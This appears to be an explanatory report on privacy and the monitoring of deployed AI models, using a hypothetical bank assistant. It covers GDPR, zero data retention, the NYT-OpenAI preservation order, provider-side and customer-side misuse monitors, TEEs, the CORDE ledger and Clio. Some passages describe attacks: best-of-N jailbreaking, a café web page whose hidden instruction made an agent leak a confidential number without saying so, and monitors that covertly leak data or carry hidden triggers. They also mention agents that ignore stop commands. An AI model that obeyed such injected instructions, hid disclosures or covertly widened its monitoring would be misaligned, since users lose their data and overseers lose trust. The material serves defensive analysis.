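A provider can keep one of these promises without making the others. OpenAI doesn't train its models on API customers' data unless they opt in, but by default it keeps logs of their prompts and the models' answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse. A promise not to train on customers' data restricts one use of the data, but doesn't stop an employee from reading it.

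The bank's provider has promised only that no employee reads the prompts, so a classifier may scan all of them. *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) describes a similar plan at OpenAI, which was developing features to keep users' data private even from its employees. Automated systems would still look for serious misuse and, as an exception, people might review the gravest cases, such as threats to someone's life.

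### What the GDPR allows a monitor to do

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. The bank is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the provider is a processor, which follows the bank's instructions. If the provider uses the conversations for its own purposes, it generally becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

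*Purpose limitation* means that an organisation must state why it collects personal data and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. If the bank tells customers that it checks conversations for leaks, it can run a leak monitor, but it can't then search the same logs for customers who mention losing their jobs so that it can cut their credit limits.

*Data minimisation* limits the data to what the purpose requires. The gateway's log is enough to show whether the assistant opened another customer's account, so the bank would struggle to justify keeping whole transcripts for that purpose. A monitor has to read the reply to find a leak like the clinic bill, but it might not need to keep the reply afterwards.

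*Storage limitation* means keeping personal data no longer than the purpose requires. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days, so the organisation has to defend the period it chooses. That period also determines what a monitor can find. In the earlier example, a customer makes twenty requests that each double the odds of misuse, and the monitor raises its alarm at the tenth. If she spreads them evenly over 60 days, a 30-day log holds about ten at a time, just enough for an alarm. Over 120 days, the log holds about five at a time, and the odds never rise much above 32 in a million.

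The rules are stricter for *special categories* of data, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. An organisation may process such data only if a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that these rules also cover data that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. A payment reference that mentions a clinic bill is probably covered, and the man who wrote it may never have used the assistant or consented to its monitoring.

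A monitor that looks for leaks of health data has to process health data itself, and the GDPR has no general exception for safety monitoring. EU law has a specific permission for checking AI systems for bias, but no equivalent for the bank's leak monitor. Lawmakers extended the bias permission in July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, applied the GDPR to ChatGPT in a 2024 task force report. It assumed that people would eventually type personal data into a public chatbot, and held that a provider couldn't use its terms and conditions to make those users responsible for the consequences. The bank therefore can't solve its problem by asking customers not to mention their health. The board also wanted any provider that might train on users' inputs to tell them so clearly.

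That report dealt mostly with training and the accuracy of answers, and gave little guidance on logs kept to detect misuse. Ansari considers the law on monitoring deployed models less developed than the technology, even though checking each request affects users' privacy more directly than checking a training run.

### Hospitals and lawyers

Medical confidentiality doesn't always require deleting patient data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes an arrangement for US hospitals and other organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The arrangement lets Anthropic store patient data if it protects the data with encryption, access controls and audit logs.

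But if Anthropic's automated safety systems flag a conversation, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years, even under the HIPAA arrangement. These systems could easily flag a doctor's question about lethal doses by mistake. The hospital should therefore ask who can read flagged conversations and how long the provider keeps them.

Legal privilege lets a client refuse to disclose communications with a lawyer, even to a court, but generally only if the client has kept them confidential. If the bank's lawyers draft advice with the assistant, and the provider's terms let its staff read flagged prompts, an opponent could argue that the bank gave up that confidentiality. Altman wants conversations with AI to have the same protection as those with doctors and lawyers, and wrote that OpenAI was advocating for this with policymakers, but the bank can't rely on that protection unless the law provides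 it.

### Duties to keep records

The European Union's AI Act requires some of the records that privacy law discourages. Under Article 12, systems the Act classes as high-risk must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Article 26 gives deployers a similar duty and requires them to monitor the system. Article 72 requires providers to carry out *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life.

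These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to the European Parliament's summary of the amended text, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded as safety components in regulated products. The National Law Review gives credit assessment as an example of a stand-alone use and medical devices as an example of regulated products. Without the amendment, the duties for stand-alone uses would have started on 2 August 2026.

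The bank's assistant probably isn't high-risk if it only explains card payments and mortgage terms, but it probably would be if the bank let it assess whether a customer could afford the mortgage.

If the system is high-risk, the bank can usually meet both the requirement to keep logs for six months and the requirement to delete them as soon as possible. The six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR lets organisations process data to meet a legal obligation. The Act also requires logs of events, which need not be transcripts. The bank could keep a record of the time, the snapshot, the account records the gateway released and the monitor's verdict, and delete the conversation much sooner.

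Zero data retention is compatible with these duties too. The provider has to keep logs only if they are under its control, so if it stores nothing, the bank has to keep them. Under Article 26, a financial institution counts as meeting its monitoring duty if it follows the governance rules in financial services law, so the bank may not need a separate monitoring programme.

The conflict is harder to resolve when only the text can show what went wrong. In the clinic case, an event log would show only that the assistant opened the customer's own payment record, as it was allowed to. To find the leak, the bank needs the reply, which contains another person's health data, and a duty to log events doesn't clearly permit the bank to keep it. Until December 2027, the bank can't cite this duty and has to justify its logs in some other way, such as by its legitimate interest in running a safe service.

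### Zero data retention as a contract term

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a thief can't steal old conversations and an employee can't look them up. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises that the company's staff can't review ZDR customers' content, except images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI's automated safety systems still assess each exchange.

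OpenAI and Anthropic both require customers to get approval for ZDR. Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation, so if the bank registered a new organisation for its mortgage team, ZDR wouldn't automatically apply to it. OpenAI makes ZDR customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, which shifts some of the monitoring to the bank.

Some features are exceptions because they can't work without storage. OpenAI's service for saved conversations keeps them until the customer deletes them, and Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days. Anthropic warns that its API may not block such features for zero-data-retention customers. One programmer at the bank could therefore cause thousands of conversations to be stored by choosing the wrong feature.

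Other exceptions depend on what the conversation contains. Even under ZDR, Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse because the law requires it to report them.

The provider may also reserve the right to withdraw ZDR. To investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI can, after written notice, make models ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer. Its staff may then read flagged content. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for several recent models, a policy that led to a dispute in 2026. The bank's contract should cover what happens to the promise about employees if the provider uses this right.

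When zero data retention (ZDR) works as intended, an investigator at the provider has little evidence. Billing records may show when a request arrived and how long it was, and a classifier's result may also remain. Without the text, the investigator can't check that result or rerun the request to find out which model answered.

The provider also can't search past conversations for a problem it has only just learned about. Suppose a researcher publishes a new trick for extracting account data. A provider that handles ten million conversations a month and keeps them for 30 days could search all ten million for earlier uses of the trick, but with ZDR it could only watch for new ones.

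OpenAI expects ZDR customers to investigate alerts using their own records, so the bank has to decide what to keep. Those records may be incomplete. If the provider sends the bank only a summary of the model's reasoning and deletes the rest, nobody has the full text.

### A court order to keep deleted chats

In 2025 a US court overrode OpenAI's promise to delete users' conversations. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to use ChatGPT's past answers as evidence. In January, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. She asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited users' wishes and numerous privacy laws as obstacles.

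On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. In June, OpenAI objected that the order forced it to abandon its commitment to let users control whether it kept their conversations. Judge Sidney Stein, who was in charge of the case, refused to overrule Wang, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

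The order affected users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without ZDR. Lightcap (2025), in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, explained that the order didn't affect ZDR customers because OpenAI had never stored their data. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers were also exempt.

The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, ended OpenAI's duty to save new data as of 26 September, with the parties' agreement. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to certain websites, wherever the users were. Lightcap wrote that only a small, audited legal and security team could access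 the saved data, and that OpenAI would not hand it over at that time.

OpenAI did have to hand over other conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes a random sample of 20 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding those of business and API customers. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant chats. On 5 January 2026, Stein upheld Wang's order to produce all 20 million in anonymised form, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

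The dispute over deletion continued in July 2026, when the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting chat logs and hiding its ability to search their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). These are allegations, not findings. As of 2 November, the main copyright case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

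A promise to delete data after 30 days therefore holds only if no court intervenes first, and the bank should tell its customers so. Zero data retention (ZDR) was safer in this case because the order made OpenAI keep logs it would otherwise have deleted, but didn't make it start recording. But if a ZDR customer keeps its own transcripts, a court could order it to preserve them.

### Whether monitoring does more harm than good

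Opponents of monitoring argue that it harms the people being monitored. A customer with gambling debts may not ask the assistant for help if he thinks the bank will read the conversation or use it against him. This chilling effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the questions people decide not to ask.

Stored conversations can also leak, and most of them belong to innocent people. If the provider whose monitor raises about 10,000 alarms a month keeps every flagged conversation for two years, it will eventually hold about 240,000, and only about 240 of them will be harmful. Flagged conversations may also be unusually sensitive, since conversations about crime, illness or violence are more likely to trigger an alarm.

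Repurposing is the best documented of these harms. Chats that ChatGPT users had written for other purposes became evidence in a copyright case. Anonymising the chats reduces the harm but may not remove it. When OpenAI objected to producing the 20 million conversations, it cited Paul Ohm's work on how anonymisation fails. OpenAI also had an interest in withholding the chats, since they could help its opponents. Stein found that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, given the protections in place, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

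But users aren't the only people with something to lose. The man whose clinic bill leaked wasn't in the conversation, and monitoring may be the only way to protect his privacy, even though it intrudes on the customer's. It may also be the only way to protect the victims of a fraudster who uses the assistant to plan a scam. If one provider stops monitoring, people with harmful plans also have a reason to switch to it.

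I think neither side wins outright, because the harms and benefits come from different parts of monitoring. 

The risk that data will be breached or repurposed depends mostly on how much the provider stores and for how long. A classifier can catch many harmful requests without storing anything. The case against monitoring is therefore strongest when a provider keeps everyone's conversations for a long time, and much weaker when software checks a reply and keeps only a verdict. However, such software can't link requests or help anyone investigate an old complaint.

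### A complaint after the text is gone

Suppose the man with the clinic bill learns in May that the woman he paid knows about his treatment. She says the bank's assistant told her in January, and he complains to the bank. Under ZDR, the provider kept nothing. The bank deleted the conversation after 30 days and has only its event log, which shows that the assistant opened her payment record and that the filter found no problem.

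Both companies may have followed their retention rules, but neither can tell him what the assistant revealed. Under Zhao's rules for verdicts, his claim is undecidable because the record of the assistant's reply is missing.

If the woman saved the conversation, the bank could check her copy against a signed receipt. The bank would need her cooperation and the exact text, and it would have to keep receipts for longer than it keeps conversations.

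The bank could instead keep encrypted transcripts until the deadline for complaints and require two departments to approve each decryption. It could then answer him, but it would be storing months of sensitive conversations, mostly from customers who never complain, and a court could order it to decrypt them.

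## Automated monitoring of conversations the provider's staff cannot read

In June 2026 Anthropic decided to keep 30 days of prompts and answers from its most capable models, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), so that its monitors could compare requests over time. Many business customers objected, and by November Anthropic was letting them store the text themselves while software searched it for signs of misuse. OpenAI has developed a similar system. Both companies promise, as the bank's provider did, that none of their staff can read the stored conversations. The bank has to trust the monitoring software, so it needs to know what that software does.

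### Anthropic's argument for keeping 30 days of traffic

The June policy covered Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and any later models of similar capability. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Anthropic already kept its consumer users' conversations, so the change affected only organisations with ZDR. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the reasons, which amount to an argument with four premises:

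1. Serious misuse is spread over many requests.
2. It becomes visible only when software examines those requests together.
3. Examining them together requires stored prompts and answers.
4. The provider has to hold what is stored.

There is good evidence that some misuse is spread over many requests or sessions. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each has a 1% chance, at least one of 300 will succeed about 95% of the time. Anthropic also mentions espionage and extortion campaigns. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Anthropic's September threat report describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Someone using a company's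 stolen login may also send requests that each look ordinary.

These examples justify different amounts of storage. An hour of traffic, or a count of blocked requests, would be enough to reveal a burst of near-identical prompts, but not an espionage campaign that lasts for weeks. The provider could delete the text and add up each request's classifier scores, but the scores would cover only what the classifier was built to detect at the time, and nobody could reread the context to tell a security researcher from an attacker.

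The case for storing some text is fairly strong, but it doesn't establish how many days the text should be kept. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic never explained why the period should be 30 days.

The argument's weakest premise is that the provider must hold the text. Software has to read the text, but it can do that in someone else's storage. OpenAI rejected this premise but accepted the rest of the argument. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI says it needs context over time to detect some risks, but thinks it can get that context while preserving zero data retention. The best reason for the provider to hold the text is that a dishonest customer could otherwise destroy it.

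Anthropic had tried to limit its staff's access to the retained conversations. By default nobody could read them. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access went into a log that the reviewers couldn't change. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required Anthropic to keep it. Even with these sensible controls, the arrangement would break the promise to the bank.

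### Why customers objected

Anthropic had acknowledged that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

Some of the first complaints came from users of Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's cloud company, AWS, offers other companies' models. In a notice quoted in the forum thread *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic*, AWS warned them that their data would leave AWS's security boundary if they used the new models. InfoQ (2026) noted that some teams had chosen Bedrock because their data stayed within that boundary.

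By November AWS was storing the data itself and not sharing it with the companies that made the models. But according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, its staff could review flagged traffic from Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For a bank that wants nobody at its provider to read its prompts, the change only means that AWS employees might read them instead of the model makers' employees.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the objections more fully. A company that lets a new vendor hold sensitive data may have to notify all its customers, change its contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Many companies also handle material that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. The companies accepted that a person should check the alarms, but wanted one of their own staff to do it.

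Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and said more than 100 customers had helped design it, including every US bank classed as globally systemically important. Help Net Security rightly cautions that the customers' input was feedback from a self-selected group of large buyers.

Until EFS was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR on the Fable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this offer to customers' own internal business applications, with some exceptions for products built on Claude, and lets Anthropic change or withdraw it. The bank's assistant serves the public, so the bank would need to ask whether it qualifies. AWS plans to end the temporary arrangement on Bedrock on 31 December 2026.

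### Where the data goes

EFS entered public beta on 23 November. To use it, the bank sets up storage in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit log. When a customer asks the assistant a question, the model processes it as usual and the ordinary safety classifiers check it. The system then moves the prompt and answer to the bank's storage and deletes the temporary copies. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation, the stored records can also include the model's reasoning.

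Monitoring software later scans these records for patterns across requests. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs this software and the data never leaves its systems. The software looks for misuse by people, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for agents that go beyond what their users intended.

Accounts differ on when the software reads the records. Anthropic's announcement describes continuous analysis of a "rolling window" of traffic but doesn't give the window's length. Metz reports that Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most capable models, described "occasional 15-minute scans". This could mean that each scan lasts 15 minutes or that it covers 15 minutes of traffic. If each scan covered only 15 minutes and kept nothing from earlier ones, it would miss the slow campaigns that Anthropic cited to justify storing records. The bank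 should ask Anthropic how often the scans run and how far back each one looks.

If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert file. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) lists the file's contents as the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations. The file contains none of the conversations' text. Anthropic gets a separate alert but can't open the conversations. The bank's security team reviews them and reports back to Anthropic.

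The bank may have trouble doing that review. It controls the storage and the keys, but Exame reports that the bank's staff can't read the safety records directly because of their protected format. The bank would presumably have to find the flagged conversations in its own logs. If it deletes those logs after a week, it could receive an alarm about a conversation it can no longer read.

On Anthropic's own platform, EFS applies to requests through the main interface for sending messages, but not automatically to uploaded files, batch jobs or managed agent sessions. Customer-owned storage, customer-controlled keys and fully automated review are separate options, so the bank has to switch on all three.

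OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes an OpenAI representative on requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack. OpenAI also wants to catch agents that keep acting after someone tells them to stop.

Under Private Safety Processing, customers with ZDR keep their conversations on infrastructure they control. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the conversations itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both cases, OpenAI's software searches related conversations, and OpenAI receives a safety signal containing only the category and severity of the problem.

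| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
| Who controls the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider receives | An alert and other metadata | Category and severity |
| What the customer receives | An alert file with conversation identifiers | The full alert |
| Who reviews the text | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
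| How the customer responds or appeals | It reports its findings to Anthropic | It can choose to share evidence with OpenAI |

OpenAI published a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing on 22 September. Anthropic's retention policy refers to a white paper about the threats and privacy controls behind it, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published one specifically about EFS.

### What the bank can check for itself

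The bank can confirm where the records are and who has permission to open them. Its audit log should show when the monitoring software reads them. The bank can also test some retention settings. For example, according to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock blocks a request if the customer has chosen zero retention and the model requires storage, which the bank can check by sending one such request.

But the monitoring software has to decrypt the text to search it. The bank controls the key, so it can cut off the software's access, but it can't control what the software does with text it has already decrypted. An audit log that shows the software reading a record at noon doesn't show whether it then copied the record elsewhere.

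The bank also cannot directly confirm that the provider deleted its temporary copies, or that the alert the provider received contains no more than the one the bank received. Nor does the storage location of the records prevent an engineer from reading a prompt while the model is processing it. On all three points, the bank relies on the provider's assurances, backed by its contract and any outside audits.

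With the provider's agreement, the bank could test the monitor by staging 20 harmless imitations of attacks, each spread over several sessions, and counting the alerts. If the monitor caught all 20, the bank could say with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than about 14% of attacks like those. The provider shouldn't know in advance which sessions belong to the test.

### Monitoring inside a TEE

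OpenAI's Private Inference is a step towards hiding conversations from the company even while the model processes them. In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of it with a few customers. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reported that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the technical details, customers, price or launch date. The project's leader said OpenAI was acquiring more confidential computing capacity, which suggests the service runs in TEEs.

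Altman's announcement mentioned Private Safety Processing too, but OpenAI hasn't explained how the two would work together. The safety checks would have to run inside a TEE, because the text is readable only there. One possible design would work as follows:

1. The bank's software checks the attestation and sends an encrypted prompt to the TEE.
2. The TEE decrypts the prompt, and the model and classifiers process it there.
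3. The TEE encrypts the conversation and sends it to the bank's storage.
4. Later, a monitor inside another attested TEE receives the key, searches the stored conversations and sends out only a safety signal.

The bank could then use remote attestation to check which monitor was processing its conversations. It would no longer rely only on a promise that the monitor ran without human access, though it would still have to trust the hardware and whoever reviewed the code.

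But the monitor would need frequent updates, and each new version would have a different measurement. If the bank had to approve every version, attackers could exploit a newly discovered trick while the update waited. If the bank accepted anything the provider signed, the provider could install a monitor that copied out the text. Tetali, who leads the team that builds OpenAI's privacy infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved difficulties in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. As with changes to the system prompt, the TEE could record urgent updates in a transparency log before running them, and an auditor could review them within days.

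A very short safety signal can still carry private information. Suppose each review produces either "no alert" or one of 16 categories at one of four severity levels. That gives 65 possible results, which can carry log₂ 65 ≈ 6 bits. A 16-digit card number contains at most 16 × log₂ 10 ≈ 53 bits, so a dishonest monitor could send out the whole number in nine reviews, disguised as ordinary results. Limiting the signal's format doesn't prove that the monitor is honest. Shiina and colleagues describe such cumulative disclosure as an open problem for Private Safety Processing.

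### A record of everything that leaves

Shiina and colleagues' own system, CORDE, instead follows a "confine or declare" rule. A user's data stays inside the TEE unless the system first records what is about to leave, who will receive it and why. The rule also covers anything derived from the data, including a summary, a search query or a report to the provider. An answer that only the user can decrypt doesn't count as a disclosure.

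When an agent tries to send data out, the software first submits a record to the ledger, a transparency log in a separate TEE. It sends the data only after the ledger confirms that the record is permanent.

In a demonstration, a user gave an agent a confidential reference number and told it not to share the number. The user later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address without mentioning it, and the agent obeyed. Its reply contained only the opening hours. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the ledger showed the user the outgoing request with the number in it.

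The provider could try to conceal a disclosure with a split view, showing the user a different ledger from the one that recorded it. CORDE prevents this by having each ledger generate its own key pair inside its TEE, which the private key never leaves. Before sending any data, the user checks through attestation which public key the agent's software is tied to. When the user later reads the ledger, its signatures must trace back to that key. A second ledger would have a different key, so its records would fail the check.

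The user also has to know that no records are missing from the right ledger. CORDE numbers each user's records from 1. When the user asks to see them, the ledger signs the latest number together with a nonce from the user. If the latest number is 57 and record 23 is missing, the user can see that the records are incomplete.

CORDE added little delay. Shiina and colleagues gave an agent 723 tasks involving simulated online services. The average task took 154.34 seconds with CORDE and 153.66 without it, an increase of 0.44%. Recording took 0.80 seconds per task, or 0.52% of the total. Both versions ran inside TEEs, so these figures don't include the cost of the TEE. Each record took about 43 milliseconds, which would be a larger share of a short chat. But the customer wouldn't have to wait for a safety alert, because it could go out after she had received her answer.

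All 13,402 requests that arrived at the simulated services matched a record in the ledger. This is good evidence that the prototype worked in normal use, though Shiina and colleagues acknowledge it isn't a formal proof. Their design also depends on someone reading the ledger. The provider could record a message in a code that only it understands, and the record would be complete but useless to the bank. The researchers assume a provider would avoid this because the suspicious record would remain for others to find.

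### A false alarm

Suppose the bank's fraud team uses the provider's model to study how criminals trick customers into revealing passwords. The team asks for dozens of example messages over two weeks, and the monitor flags the pattern as a criminal campaign.

With EFS, the bank gets the conversation identifiers, reads its own copies of the conversations and tells Anthropic that the work was legitimate. Anthropic can't check that claim against the text, so it has to decide how far to trust the bank. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI can use the signal to decide whether to act against the account. The bank can appeal by sending OpenAI the conversations, but they may contain details of real victims, so it may have to choose between protecting its customers' privacy and restoring its access. When OpenAI previewed the system, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*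 noted that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives.

The bank would also have to review false alarms. At the earlier rates of 0.1% false alarms and 15 minutes per review, a million conversations a month would mean 250 hours of work, more than one full-time job. The provider would have done this work under the June policy.

CORDE suggests a less intrusive way to appeal. After the café demonstration, an investigating agent read the conversation inside the TEE and wrote the provider a short report that identified the hidden instruction as the cause of the leak and left out the secret number. The ledger recorded the report before the provider received it. The bank could ask for a similar report on its fraud team's work. But this was one demonstration with invented data, and someone's intentions would be harder to establish than the cause of a leak.

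### A customer who is the wrongdoer

Suppose a company that poses as a lender uses the model to break into banks. The monitor detects the campaign and sends the alert file to the company's own security team, which reports finding nothing wrong.

The provider also gets an alert and can suspend the account, but it has little evidence for deciding whether to do so. In the earlier example of ten harmful sessions among ten million, only about nine of 109 alarms were true, even after a second review. A provider that suspended every customer with an alarm would mostly suspend innocent ones. If it waited for proof, the false lender could refuse to share the text and carry on.

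The lender could also tamper with the evidence, since the text is in its storage. The provider can make this harder by keeping a digest of each record and stopping the service if records disappear or change, but a digest can't restore a deleted conversation. The alert also warns the lender that the monitor has flagged it. CORDE's rule would make this warning problem worse, because it gives the user a full record of every disclosure, with no exception for an investigation.

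The provider can still block individual requests with its filters and choose which customers to accept. OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from a customer to investigate severe risks, but it has to give written notice first. Monitoring with customer-held text works much better against a thief with a stolen login than against a malicious customer, because the company that owns the login wants to catch the thief.

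This is the main disadvantage of giving up provider custody. I think it is worth accepting for a regulated bank, which has its own supervisors and a lot to lose, but a provider would have less reason to offer the same terms to a new company it knows little about.

### A monitor that quietly does more

The provider could later change what a cyberattack monitor looks for. For example, it could make the monitor flag conversations in which the bank discusses moving to a competitor, and report them under an existing category such as "suspicious automation, low severity".

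Under EFS or Private Safety Processing, the bank's audit log would look the same, because the monitor was already reading every conversation. If the provider didn't send the bank copies of the new alerts, the bank wouldn't see them. The contract may forbid the change, but the bank would have no evidence that it had happened.

Attestation would help only if the measurement included everything that determines what the monitor looks for: its code, its classifier's weights, the instructions to any AI reviewer and the definitions of the categories. Even then, the bank would learn only that the monitor had changed, and someone would still have to find out how.

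CORDE would show the bank that more alerts were leaving, but each one would still be labelled "suspicious automation". The bank could investigate by running invented conversations about changing providers through the assistant and checking whether the ledger recorded an alert. If several triggered alerts and similar conversations on other topics didn't, the bank would have good reason to demand an explanation. This test could easily miss a narrower trigger, such as the name of one competitor.

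An outside assessor with access to the monitor's code and instructions could look for hidden triggers directly. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The bank should ask whether these evaluations include Private Safety Processing, and whether the assessors can confirm that the version they examined is the one monitoring the bank's conversations.

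## What aggregate statistics can and cannot reveal

The monitors that search stored traffic produce alerts about particular customers. *Aggregate monitoring* reports only patterns across many conversations, such as "about 4,000 customers asked about an unfamiliar payment this month". A supervisor could use that figure without reading anyone's conversation.

Aggregation produces a table of totals with no transcripts in it, whereas removing names still leaves a record of each conversation. Someone who knows that a customer received €180 on 4 March could search the nameless transcripts for that payment, find hers and read the rest.

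Aggregate statistics can still reveal information about individuals. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The remaining conversation must have shown high frustration. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply the same three criteria to any data, including aggregate statistics: whether someone could isolate a person's record, link it to other information, or infer something about the person. The answer can differ depending on who holds the data, and the board considers it good practice to reassess the risk periodically.

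### How Clio works

Anthropic's system for aggregate monitoring is called Clio, or more recently Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it processes a sample of conversations:

1. A small language model summarises each conversation, for instance by stating what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning and groups similar summaries into clusters.
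3. The software drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads some of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, while random guessing would get 5% right. Its accuracy was lower, at 84%, on a similar set about harmful subjects, perhaps partly because Claude was reluctant to write realistic examples.

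They also had a model rate how much private information remained at each stage for 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the original conversations contained details that could identify a person or small group. The share fell to 1.5% for the summaries and to zero for the cluster descriptions. But with 100 conversations per cluster, the size in the paper's cost estimate, the test would cover only 50 descriptions. Finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is compatible with leaks in up to 6% of cluster descriptions overall.

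Clio's protections can also fail under attack. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that an attack on a local copy of Clio could reveal private medical facts from some targeted chats. In a run of 100,000 chats, it did so for 2% of the targets. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. In a separate audit, privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from clusters that Anthropic was about to publish, and failed.

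When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate misuse, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts. This helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that produced search-engine spam, although none of the conversations broke the rules on its own. But a system that leads investigators to particular accounts is no longer aggregate monitoring, so the bank should ask which version its provider runs.

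### Studies by outside researchers

In spring 2026 Anthropic let outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR study how people use Claude (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Each team wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only the resulting categories and totals. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

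Mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because it strongly suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters. It also warns that a model asked to criticise a conversation will find something to criticise. If the bank asked "Whose data did the assistant reveal?" without allowing the answer "nobody's", it could count a leak in every conversation, even where there was none.

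Another reason clusters are a poor way to measure leak rates is that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. A cluster called "revealing payment details" could therefore grow from one month to the next even if the assistant's behaviour stayed the same. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and clusters for understanding what each category contains. Clio's published accuracy figures don't show how well it would detect leaks, because they cover conversation topics, not judgements about the model's behaviour.

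None of these studies included Team, Enterprise or API customers, so the bank would have to ask its provider for a separate report on the bank's own assistant.

### Formal guarantees and what they cost

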